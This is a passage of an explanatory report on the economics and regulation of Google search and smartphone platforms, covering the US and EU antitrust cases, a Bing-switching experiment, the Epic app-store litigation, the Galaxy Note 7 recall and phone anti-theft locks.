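Google's larger rivals did not see search as their main business. Yahoo, Excite and Lycos earned money from banner advertisements and added news, email and games to keep visitors on their own pages. Excite turned down a chance to buy Google for less than $1 million in 1999. In 2000, Yahoo hired Google to supply results when its own directory had none, which brought Google many more queries and introduced it to Yahoo's users.

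PageRank alone probably would not have kept Google ahead for long. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg developed a similar method at about the same time, and other search engines soon analysed links too.

### Selling advertisements by auction

GoTo.com, a search company that opened in 1998, let advertisers bid for places in its results and charged them only when someone clicked. Google began charging per click in 2002. It ranked each advertisement by multiplying the bid by how often people clicked on the advertisement, so the highest bidder did not always come first.

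Suppose one florist bids $1.00 per click and 1% of people who see its advertisement click on it. Another bids $0.40 per click, but 4% click. For every thousand people who see each advertisement, the first bid is worth $10 and the second $16, so the second florist gets the top place. It pays only what it needs to stay ahead, about $0.25 per click. This system gave advertisers a reason to write advertisements that people wanted to click on, and it made more money from each search.

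An ad auction also earns more when more advertisers bid, and advertisers prefer the search engine with the most users. The same query could therefore earn Google more than it would earn a smaller rival. This is a network effect on the advertisers' side of the market. People who search gain little from it directly, but it gave Google more money to spend on engineers, computers and contracts.

### Learning from clicks

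A search engine can learn a lot from clicks on the results for a common phrase, but much less about a phrase that only a few people type each year. A search engine with more users receives more of these rare phrases. In a study that the court discussed, 93% of the distinct phrases appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. The court found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years.

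Rivals say they are trapped because they need data to attract users and users to collect data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the UK competition authority, which called this problem a "catch 22" in 2020. The authority was concerned that making it easier to switch search engines would achieve little until rivals had enough data to improve.

### Paying to be the default

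Google paid for access to users from early on. In 2002 it won a contract with America Online, then the largest American internet provider, partly by guaranteeing a minimum payment. Google was already the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser when it began sharing the advertising revenue from Safari searches with Apple in 2005. It later made similar agreements with Mozilla, phone manufacturers and mobile networks.

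By 2021 these payments came to $26.3 billion a year, nearly four times all of Google's other search costs combined. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022 through its 36% share of revenue from Safari searches.

A rival with lower advertising revenue could struggle to match such an offer. Suppose a Safari search earns Google 10 cents and would earn a rival 3 cents. Google can pay Apple 3.6 cents and keep the rest, but the rival could not match this even if it gave Apple all 3 cents. Quality also mattered. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that no price from Microsoft would have persuaded Apple to make Bing its default.

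Good results brought users to Google, and users brought advertisers. Google used the revenue from its ad auction to pay to be the default search engine, which brought more queries and gave it more clicks to learn from. Google's critics and defenders mostly agree on this sequence, but they disagree about whether the default contracts kept rivals out or whether Google would have stayed just as far ahead without them.

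### What the court decided

The United States sued Google in October 2020. Having a monopoly is legal, but section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from gaining or keeping one by excluding competitors. Judge Amit Mehta therefore had to decide whether Google had a monopoly and whether its contracts had helped maintain it.

The court found that Google handled 89.2% of American queries in 2020, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. High costs, Google's brand, its control of defaults and its lead in data protected this position. Google had also raised text advertisement prices "substantially above the competitive level", according to a passage of the opinion quoted in Israel's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

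The contracts covered about half of all American queries. Another 20% came from people who had downloaded Google's Chrome browser, so only about 30% came through a browser or search bar that did not have Google as its default. Mehta concluded that the contracts closed off much of the market and "impair rivals' opportunities to compete" (Fortune, 2024). The contracts also deprived rivals of the data they needed to improve and gave them less reason to invest.

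Mehta also acknowledged that Google had the best search engine, the result of years of hiring skilled engineers and making good decisions. He did not find that Bing or any other company would have overtaken Google without the contracts. Under the appeals court's 2001 decision against Microsoft, the government only had to show that the conduct could have contributed significantly to keeping the monopoly. A stricter test would make such cases very hard to win, because nobody can know which companies might have entered the market without the conduct. Mehta therefore did not determine how much smaller Google would have been without the contracts.

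### An experiment with 1,461 people

Allcott and colleagues tried to measure this directly. In March and April 2024, they recruited American computer users through Prolific, an online survey service, and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches for about two months. Their final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom were using Google at the start.

The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups. The control group learned how to change its bookmarks. The active-choice group had to pick a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then also had to make an active choice. The default-change group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded its members to switch back.

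| Group of Google users | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | 73% | About 40% |

These shares include people who turned down the money. The table excludes members of the switch-bonus group who also saw altered Bing pages.

Hardly anyone in the active-choice group left Google, which suggests that people did not stay only because switching was a nuisance. The switch-bonus group faced the same choice two weeks later, and far more of them chose Bing. The main difference was that many of them had tried it. Their ratings of Bing had improved, and in an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, while 57% said they had become used to it. Some of the improvement had little to do with search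 results, because participants also rated Bing's AI chat and rewards programme more highly.

The default-change group shows the effect of inattention. Of those who kept using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to stay. More people accepted the default-change offer than the two-week offer, which accounts for some of the difference between the groups. But even among people who switched, Bing's share after two months was higher in the default-change group, at 46% compared with 35% in the two-week group.

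Many users cared little which search engine they used, and a payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31% for two weeks. Others had a strong preference, and a payment of $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

Worse results also drove away fewer people than one might expect. For some participants, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page. They noticed the drop in quality and clicked on the top link much less often, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

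### Defaults that keep people from trying a rival

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose between Google and Bing. In the model, users leave their default only if they think about their search engine and believe that the alternative is better by enough to justify the effort of switching. The researchers estimate that 34% of users never think about their search engine and that the effort of switching hardly matters. Among Google users who do think about it, few believe that Bing is worth switching to, partly because they underestimate it.

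The researchers then simulated several policies for desktop search. They measured the benefit to consumers in dollars per person per year, counting a user's preference for one search engine over the other but not later improvements to either engine.

| Change | Effect on Bing's share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs | From 11% to 24% | $6 gain |
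| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | 1.3 points higher | Small gain |
| Make Bing the default in every browser | 39 points higher | $73 loss |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | About 15 points higher | Almost none |
| Give Bing Google's search and click data | Little change | Little change |

The experiment supports the view that Google leads Bing on computers mainly because of its quality. Even if users were fully informed and paid attention to their choice, about three-quarters would choose Google. Defaults explain much of the rest of Google's lead, mostly because people who start with Google never learn how much they would like Bing.

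This supports the court's view that defaults protect Google, but not its view that data is so important. Using Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than their other results. In their analysis, each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement, so a start-up with few users should gain more from Google's data than Bing, which already has years of its own.

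The experiment also used Bing as it was in 2024. If Microsoft or a start-up had held Apple's default for ten years, it would have had more revenue and more reason to invest, and might have built a better search engine. The court was partly concerned about this lost improvement, which a two-month experiment cannot measure. But becoming the default does not guarantee success. Mozilla made Yahoo the American default in its Firefox browser in 2014 and returned to Google three years later.

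Participants were younger and better educated than the average American adult, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. The experiment left out phones, where Google's share is higher and changing a default may be harder. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft's research division, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

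### The remedies

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December. The remedies last six years, according to Badini (2025), a lawyer at Winston & Strawn.

The government had asked the judge to make Google sell Chrome, and possibly its Android phone system later. He refused because these were assets "which Google did not use to effect any illegal restraints", as PPC Land quotes the ruling. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, because a ban could hurt the companies that receive the money, such as Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. A ban might also have saved Google billions of dollars without changing the default, since Apple could have kept Google for nothing.

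The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) instead limits what Google can ask for in return. Google may not pay a phone maker on condition that it leaves out a competing search engine, or require it to install Google Search in order to get Google's app store. Default agreements can last no more than a year, and Apple must be free to promote competitors and to choose a different default for each device or feature.

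Google also has to help "qualified competitors", companies that meet security standards and have a credible plan to compete in search. It must give them a list of the pages in its index, with details such as when it last visited each page, and some of the user data behind two of its ranking systems. It does not have to reveal its algorithms. For five years, Google must also provide results for some of these competitors' queries, for a fee. In the first year, it can answer at most 40% of a competitor's American queries, and the limit then falls so that competitors have to build their own search engines.

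The judgment applies the same limits to Google's generative AI products, including its Gemini assistant. For example, Google cannot pay a phone maker to exclude ChatGPT, and a default agreement for Gemini must also end after a year. AI companies can qualify for the search data and use it in their own assistants. Google proposed looser terms for its AI products, but Mehta rejected them (May, 2025, *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*). The rules for Gemini are a precaution, since the court had not found that Google had a monopoly in AI.

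If Allcott and colleagues are right, the data won't help Bing much. Yearly contracts could help more, because a competitor that wins even one would reach people who have never tried it. But Google can still outbid its competitors every year. Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

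### The appeal

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose the better product and that there is no evidence they would have picked a rival without the contracts, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). If the ruling stands, Google wants the court at least to bar AI companies from receiving the data, because it says they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history".

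The Justice Department and the states want the appeals court to uphold the ruling and to consider banning Google from paying to be the default search engine (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). The states argue that without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

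The remedies formally took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May, Google still did not have to share any data, because a technical committee had yet to settle the privacy safeguards and licence terms. At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta said he was concerned that the preparations were dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the committee told him that AI companies could receive Google's search results without being able to use them for "grounding", which means giving them to an AI model to base its answers on (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

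### Europe's cases and the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating Google in 2010. In 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion for showing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results. The EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2024.

A second decision, in 2018, was closer to the American case. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for requiring phone makers to install its search app and Chrome if they wanted its app store, and for paying some of them to install no other search engine. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2022 but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. A court annulled a further fine of €1.49 billion for restrictions on search advertisements on other companies' websites.

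After the 2018 decision, Google began showing Android users in Europe a screen where they could choose a search engine. From 2020 it made competitors bid for places on the screen, but it dropped the auction in 2021 after the competitors complained. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo that found the European screen had only small effects, as the Allcott experiment would predict. In Russia, the local search engine Yandex gained considerably more from a similar screen, which Google agreed to in 2017. Russians already knew Yandex well, so they did not need to try it before choosing it.

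The EU then passed a general law, the Digital Markets Act, so that it would not have to prove each abuse separately. Since March 2024, the Act has required the largest platforms to follow a list of rules. Google must offer choice screens and may not favour its own services in search results. It must also offer competing search engines access, on fair terms, to data on rankings, queries and clicks.

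### Seventeen years from dominance to remedy

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Google's dominance | 80% of queries by 2009 | Dominant in most countries from 2008, according to the Commission |
| First decision against its search practices | August 2024 | June 2017 |
| First limits on default agreements | February 2026 | October 2018 |
| Duty to share search data | Ordered in December 2025, not yet working in October 2026 | March 2024 |

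By this measure, the United States took about 17 years to limit Google's default agreements, and the EU took about 10. The starting point is somewhat arbitrary, because dominance is legal in both places and governments can act only against its abuse. Most of the American delay came before the government sued. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for antitrust with the Justice Department, began investigating Google in 2011 but ended the search inquiry in January 2013 without suing. The Justice Department sued almost eight years later, and the remedies took effect a little over five years after that.

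ChatGPT appeared while the American case was waiting for trial. It had been available for more than three years when the first limits took effect. Mehta had to write rules for products that did not exist when the government sued.

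## How smartphones settled into two platforms

In 2007, the year of the first iPhone, about 85% of the smartphones sold ran Symbian (which Nokia used), Microsoft's Windows Mobile or BlackBerry's own software. Ten years later, all three systems had practically disappeared, although the companies behind them had money, customers and years of experience, and Nokia knew the iPhone was coming. Apple and Google replaced them, and both then faced lawsuits and new laws over how they run their app stores.

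### Ten years of sales

The research firm Gartner counts the smartphones people buy each year. domain-b's *Global smartphone sales growth declines to 3.7 per cent in 4Q2008* reprints Gartner's figures for 2007, and DeviceGuru's *Android now #2 in smartphone shipments* reprints those for 2010. Gartner (2018) gives the figures for 2017.

| System | 2007 | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 63.5% | 37.6% | Under 0.1% |
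| Windows | 12.0% | 4.2% | Under 0.1% |
| BlackBerry | 9.6% | 16.0% | Under 0.1% |
| Apple's iOS | 2.7% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Google's Android | Not yet on sale | 22.7% | 85.9% |
| Others | 12.2% | 3.8% | Under 0.1% |

A company could lose market share while selling more phones. Sales of Symbian phones rose from 78 million in 2007 to 112 million in 2010, and BlackBerry's sales quadrupled, so managers who looked only at their own sales had little reason for alarm. BlackBerry's sales later collapsed, falling from 34 million phones in 2012 to 19 million in 2013 (Gartner, 2014). It sold only 208,000 in the last quarter of 2016 (Gartner, 2017).

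The market was also still small when Nokia led it. People bought 122 million smartphones in 2007 and 1.5 billion in 2017. Most eventual smartphone owners had not chosen a platform by 2007, so an early lead was less valuable than it looked.

### Apps and users

App developers and phone buyers can shut out a small system because each group follows the other. Suppose one phone owner in 100 buys a $2 app, and the developer keeps $1.40 of each sale. The developer earns $1.4 million from a system with 100 million users and $70,000 from one with 5 million. If adapting the app to either system costs $100,000, the developer will adapt it for the large system but not the small one, which then becomes less attractive to buyers.

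Symbian lost even though it began with by far the most users, so this loop between users and developers does not explain its failure. Developers inside and outside Nokia found Symbian hard to work with, and many of its users had phones with small screens and little reason to install apps. A large user base attracts developers only if those users are likely to want apps.

The loop helps explain why Microsoft and BlackBerry could not recover. Microsoft replaced Windows Mobile with Windows Phone in 2010, but the new system did not run the old one's apps, so Microsoft had to attract developers again. Instagram did not reach Windows Phone until late 2013, and Snapchat never did. BlackBerry had loyal users who liked its keyboard, email and messaging service, but it did not release a modern touch-screen system until January 2013, after Android and iOS had taken 85% of sales in 2012.

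### One maker or many

Apple designs the iPhone, writes its operating system and runs its app store. A developer therefore has only a few models to test an app on, and Apple can change the hardware and software together. The first iPhone lacked the fast 3G data connection that Nokia's N95 already had, but it was much easier to use. Apple kept its prices high and, as Gartner observed in early 2011, did not aim for the mass market.

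Google took almost the opposite approach. It could give Android away because it earned money from searches and advertisements on the phones. Olivarez-Giles (2011) reported in *Google's Android dethrones Nokia's Symbian as world's top smart phone operating system* that Google made no handsets, but HTC, LG, Motorola and Samsung had all adopted its system. They could offer Android phones at many prices in many countries at once, and sales rose from 7 million in 2009 to 67 million in 2010. Android also did not depend on any one manufacturer's success. When Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 because its batteries caught fire, owners could buy another brand of Android phone and keep their apps.

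### Nokia from the inside

*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts. One manager said Nokia had known about the iPhone roughly a year ahead and had "pretty good specifications for it". Another recalled that the chief executive brought up touch screens at every executive meeting. Yet Nokia did not launch its first touch-screen phone until October 2008, and its first high-end phone with only a touch screen came two years after that.

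Vuori and Huy blame Nokia's failure in smartphones on fear among its managers. Top managers were afraid of competitors and investors, so they set tight deadlines. Middle managers were more afraid of their bosses and of losing their positions, so they promised too much and hid delays and poor test results. Nokia's leaders had little software expertise and did not realise how far behind the work was. They also moved engineers from the operating system to individual phones, which helped the next launch but left the software weak.

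On this account, pressure to catch up kept bad news from the people who most needed to hear it. The evidence is limited because the interviews took place after Nokia was known to have failed, and middle managers had a reason to blame their superiors. The researchers showed their explanation to 23 interviewees and 21 agreed with it, but former colleagues may have come to share the same story. *The curse of agility*, a historical study of Nokia, treats fear as one of the simple explanations. It examines the company's choices of technology and organisation, and argues that Nokia's last big strategic decisions made matters worse.

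In February 2011, Nokia's new chief executive, Stephen Elop, sent employees a memo comparing the company to a man on a burning oil platform who has to jump into freezing water or die. Engadget's *Nokia CEO Stephen Elop rallies troops in brutally honest 'burning platform' memo* (2011) printed the full text. Elop wrote that Apple's share of phones costing over $300 had risen from 25% to 61% in two years, while cheap Chinese phones were taking Nokia's customers in poorer countries. He warned that MeeGo, the system meant to succeed Symbian, might be on only one phone by the end of the year. "The battle of devices has now become a war of ecosystems," he wrote, and Nokia had to build or join one.

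Elop knew the company's problems well, but he had come from Microsoft and was about to announce that Nokia would use Microsoft's software, so he had a reason to make staying with Symbian look impossible. He also wrote that Android had just overtaken Nokia in smartphone sales. This was true of Nokia's own phones, but Gartner's count, which included other manufacturers' Symbian phones, still put Symbian slightly ahead.

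The first Nokia phones with Microsoft's software appeared in October 2011, according to MIT Technology Review's *Nokia's Stephen Elop Speaks* (2011). For the eight months before that, Nokia had been selling phones with a system it had publicly given up on. Microsoft's share reached just 3.2% in 2013. Android would have given Nokia far more apps but forced it to compete with Samsung and many others that sold similar phones.

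### Why two systems survived

An iPhone can call, text and email an Android phone, so people do not have to buy the same phone as their friends. Developers can also write apps for both systems. The loop in which users attract apps and apps attract users therefore does not push everyone towards one system, but it hurts any system with too few users for developers to recover the cost of writing apps for it.

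Apple stayed well above that minimum. It sold 215 million iPhones in 2017, up from 47 million in 2010, although its share of sales was lower. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that people spent $38.5 billion in the App Store in 2017 and $20.1 billion in Google Play, even though far more people had Android phones.

Apple also left most of the market to others by refusing to license iOS. Samsung and the other manufacturers needed an operating system, and Android was free and already had apps. Microsoft at first charged them for a system with fewer apps. If Apple had licensed iOS cheaply to every manufacturer, Google might have found it much harder to expand Android's share of the market.

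Being first did not help Nokia or Microsoft, and Android passed the iPhone in yearly sales in 2010 despite starting more than a year later. Success seems to have depended on having a good touch-screen system, and developers to write for it, before most people bought their first smartphone. By the time Microsoft and BlackBerry had such systems, developers had already chosen to write for the iPhone and Android.

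### What developers pay

With only two systems left, developers could hardly refuse Apple's or Google's terms. Both companies usually took 30% of digital sales in apps, or 15% from some developers. They also restricted "steering", in which an app tells users they can pay less elsewhere. Google allowed other app stores on Android phones, but Apple allowed only its own on the iPhone.

The table shows how much a developer keeps from a $10 purchase, assuming a card company charges 3% on purchases made outside the platform's payment system.

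| Way to pay | Platform's fee | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| In the app, standard Apple fee | 30% | $7.00 |
| Through a link, Apple's American terms from 2024 | 27% | $7.00 |
| Through a link, Apple's American terms since April 2025 | None | $9.70 |
| In the app, Google's 2026 terms for new installs | 20% plus 5% for billing | $7.50 |

The source for Google's 2026 terms is Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute* (2026), which also lists a lower fee of 10% for subscriptions.

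### Epic's case against Apple

Epic Games added its own payment system to its game *Fortnite* in August 2020. Apple and Google removed *Fortnite* from their stores, and Epic sued both. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on nine of ten claims, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. Apple could keep the App Store as the only source of iPhone apps, but it had to let American developers link to other ways to pay.

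Apple then allowed links but charged up to 27% on purchases made within seven days of a click (Thubron, 2026, *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*). Developers had almost nothing to gain from using the links, and few did. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt for wilfully violating her order and barred it from charging anything on purchases made through the links. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that Apple had collected no fees on them since. In December 2025, an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said Apple could ask the lower court to allow some fee.

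The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027 (Perlman (2026), in *Justices To Hear Apple App Store Contempt Case In January*). Apple argues that the original order never mentioned commissions, and that a company can't be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order. The Justice Department supports part of this argument, but thinks Apple was rightly held in contempt over some of its restrictions on the links. Spotify, Microsoft, 32 states and the District of Columbia have backed Epic (Levytam (2026), in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The justices will not decide whether Apple has an illegal monopoly or what fee would be fair.

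### Epic's case against Google

Google lost its case in December 2023, although its system was more open than Apple's. A jury found that it had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. Google had made deals that discouraged phone makers and developers from supporting rival stores, while Apple makes every iPhone itself and needed no such deals. In the Apple case, Gonzalez Rogers considered mobile game purchases on both companies' phones, whereas the jury in the Google case treated Android app stores as a market of their own. These outcomes could give the owner of a new platform a reason to keep it closed from the start.

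Judge James Donato's injunction of October 2024 targets the loop in which users attract apps and apps attract users. Google has to carry rival stores inside Google Play and let them offer the apps in Google Play's catalogue, except those whose developers opt out. A new store can therefore have apps to offer when it opens.

Google and Epic asked Donato to replace this with a simpler way to install approved stores from outside Google Play. Tsai's *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (2026) quotes Nancy Rose, an economist advising the court, who doubted that the simpler method would help rivals overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" in time. The companies withdrew the request in July 2026. According to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026), Google planned to start supporting the stores on 22 July, and the rest of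 the settlement, including lower fees, still stands.

Rival stores may still find it hard to compete on price, because Google keeps collecting its service fee on apps that people download from its catalogue through another store. The injunction lasts only three years. Donato has asked for monthly reports on how it is working, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*.

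### Governments' cases and laws

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024, accusing the company of making it harder to leave the iPhone by restricting cloud games, messaging, smartwatches, digital wallets and apps that combine many services. According to the complaint, Apple's share of American smartphone revenue was over 65%, far above its share of phones sold worldwide. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case. The two sides were due to keep gathering evidence into early 2027, so a trial is unlikely before then.

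The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones and to let developers steer users to cheaper offers. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting such steering, and Apple appealed. The law has not made alternative stores easy to run. The software company MacPaw opened one of the first in Europe but closed it in February 2026, blaming Apple's complicated and changing terms.

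Japan's smartphone law, which took full effect in December 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and payment systems, but it does not require Apple to let people install apps directly from websites. Apple can still charge for sales outside its store, and it has set a 5% fee on digital sales in apps from other app stores in Japan.

Britain gave its competition authority the power to write separate rules for each company. The authority designated Apple and Google in October 2025, which allowed it to impose requirements but did not impose any. In February 2026, it announced commitments from both companies to review and rank apps more fairly, but the commitments did not open the iPhone to other app stores. A British tribunal had ruled in October 2025 that Apple had overcharged for app sales and owed up to £1.5 billion in damages. Apple said it would appeal.

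### Does a closed store protect users?

Apple argues that its control of the App Store keeps out malicious software and fraud, and lets it enforce privacy rules. Some evidence supports the first claim. In a 2020 report, Nokia, which by then sold network equipment, found that Android phones made up 27% of infected devices on the networks it monitored and iPhones less than 2%. But there are many more Android phones, and they often run older software, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference is due to the store.

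Google said in 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from websites and similar sources than in apps from Google Play. This compares a store that checks apps with sources that often don't, so it is a good argument for checking apps. It does not show that one store is safer than several that all check their apps.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted security as a legitimate reason for having a single store, and Epic failed to prove that a less restrictive arrangement would work as well. But she doubted some of Apple's evidence. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that Macs, which can install software from anywhere, had too much malware. She thought he was stretching the truth, because he had earlier said he had no data comparing malware on Macs and iPhones. Four years later, the British tribunal rejected a similar defence, finding that Apple's restrictions were not necessary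 or proportionate.

European law lets Apple check apps without letting it control where people buy them. Apple can take security measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", and it examines every iPhone app in the EU for known malware and other serious threats, including those from other stores. For apps from other stores, this check is narrower than a full App Store review because Apple does not apply all its content rules. Apple also can't refund a purchase that another company processed. A closed store may therefore still protect some people from scams, especially those who find it hard to judge which sellers to trust.

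Google can also set conditions for the rival stores it carries. These stores must pay $5,000 a year for reviews and keep attempts to install malware below 1%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google and Epic withdraw settlement as Play Store overhaul moves ahead*.

Security is a much weaker reason to ban links to other payment systems. A link to a payment page can lead to fraud, but people already buy things on websites, and Apple lets apps that sell physical goods take payments themselves. Evidence in the contempt case also suggested that Apple wanted its warnings to put people off. When employees were choosing the wording for the screen that appeared before a user left an app, one proposed "external website" because it sounded scary and executives would love it. The 27% commission is even harder to justify as protection, because it does not make a payment page safer.

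## Product safety, privacy and security in search and phones

Phone makers and search companies lose customers and money when a product visibly fails, which gives them a reason to be careful. A failure that makes the news often leads to a recall or an apology, then to new tests, and sometimes to a law. Competition gives less protection against dangers that customers cannot see or that affect people who are not customers.

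### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, according to Appliance Retailer. Two weeks later, Samsung stopped selling it because some batteries were catching fire, and offered to replace every phone. A formal American recall followed on 15 September. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones*, lists 92 American reports of overheating, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage.

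The replacement phones had batteries from a different supplier, and some of those overheated too. One began smoking on a passenger plane in Kentucky before take-off, and the crew evacuated everyone. Samsung stopped making and selling the phone on 10 October and then recalled all 1.9 million sold in the United States. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* counts 96 reports of overheating. Since 23 of these were new, Samsung or the regulator must have discarded some of the original 92 reports.

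In January 2017, Samsung attributed the phone fires to different defects in batteries from two suppliers. A phone battery has a thin separator between its positive and negative electrodes, and if the electrodes touch, the battery can heat up until it burns. In the battery made by Samsung's sister company Samsung SDI, the outer pouch was too tight at one corner and bent the negative electrode. In the battery made by Amperex Technology Limited (ATL), welding had left sharp points on the positive electrode that could pierce the separator. Some ATL batteries also lacked a piece of insulating tape.

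About 700 engineers tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries to reproduce the fires, according to PhoneArena's *Samsung announces final conclusions regarding the Galaxy Note 7 battery issues*. They needed to test so many because the fault was rare, with 92 reports from about a million phones, or roughly one in 11,000. At that rate, a company that tested 1,000 phones for a few weeks before launch would have only a 9% chance of seeing even one failure.

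Inspection could have caught both of the Galaxy Note7's battery faults before a battery failed. An X-ray could have shown the first fault, and taking a battery apart could have shown the second, but Samsung's quality checks included neither, according to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*. Samsung's new eight-point check includes both. The company also appointed a group of outside battery advisers, three of them professors (Samsung, 2017).

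Three outside firms ran their own investigations and agreed with Samsung, according to Electronic Design. *Korean government also blames batteries for Note7 failure* reports that a South Korean government agency also found both batteries at fault. Samsung's claim that the phone itself played no part is less certain. Instrumental, an engineering firm that took a Note 7 apart in December 2016, thought the body left the battery too little room to swell. Samsung also set the specifications its suppliers had to meet.

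### Was the launch rushed?

Bloomberg reported in September 2016 that Samsung's managers had heard the next iPhone would have few new features and had brought forward the launch of the Note 7 to take advantage. Its unnamed sources said suppliers faced pressure to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung unveiled the Note 7 about ten days earlier in the year than its predecessor, but the company said it released phones only when they were ready.

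The investigators explained how the batteries failed but did not explain why Samsung chose its launch date. A badly shaped battery pouch could have resulted from haste or from an ordinary design mistake. Much less is known about Samsung's management decisions than about NASA's, because Samsung did not have to explain them to Congress, as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire.

The evidence of haste is better for the replacement phones. According to press accounts of the investigation, ATL's batteries developed welding faults when the company increased production to supply the replacements. Samsung was trying to keep its customers at the time, and Apple's new iPhone went on sale the day after the American recall. The pressure to replace the recalled phones quickly may therefore have helped cause the faults in the new batteries.

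Samsung expected the episode to cost it more than $5 billion in profit. By January 2017, it had recovered 96% of about 3 million phones, according to Digital Trends. No Samsung phone has needed a recall on this scale since, though the new checks may not be the reason. Buyers knew which product was dangerous and could easily choose another, so Samsung had a strong reason to improve its tests even without a new law.

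### Locks against theft

Phone companies had less to lose from theft because most victims bought another phone and mobile networks sold insurance. Consumer Reports estimated that thieves took 3.1 million phones in the United States in 2013, almost twice as many as in 2012.

In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which requires the owner's Apple password before an erased iPhone can be used again, so a thief can no longer simply wipe the phone and sell it. Samsung wanted to install similar software, but George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, said that American mobile networks had refused to allow it. He suspected them of protecting their insurance income. The networks' trade association argued that hackers could use such a lock to disable people's phones.

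Figures published by New York's attorney general suggest that Apple's lock worked. In the first five months of 2014, robberies of iPhones in New York City fell 19% compared with a year earlier, while robberies and thefts of Samsung phones rose by more than 40%. Some of this rise may reflect the growing number of Samsung phones. But if thieves switched from iPhones to Samsung phones, Apple's lock protected its customers partly by exposing Samsung's to more theft. Only a lock on nearly all phones would make phone theft in general less profitable.

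In April 2014, when legislators were already considering bills to require anti-theft locks on phones, the industry promised to offer such tools voluntarily. Minnesota passed the first American law requiring the locks in May, and California followed in August. Both laws applied to new phones from July 2015. California's also required phones to prompt their owners to turn on the lock during set-up, because a lock that few people use does little to deter thieves. Manufacturers did not want to make separate phones for one state, so the law affected buyers across the country.

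In February 2015, officials reported that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock. Police work may account for some of the decline. Thieves have adapted by selling phones for parts or watching people enter their passcodes before stealing their phones. Apple added another protection in January 2024.

Competition produced the first widely used phone lock, but the mobile networks had little reason to support one. The laws made locks standard, so no company could gain an advantage by leaving them out.

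### The searches AOL released

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for academics to study. Its researchers had replaced each customer's name with the same number on every search, so anyone could still read three months of one person's searches together.

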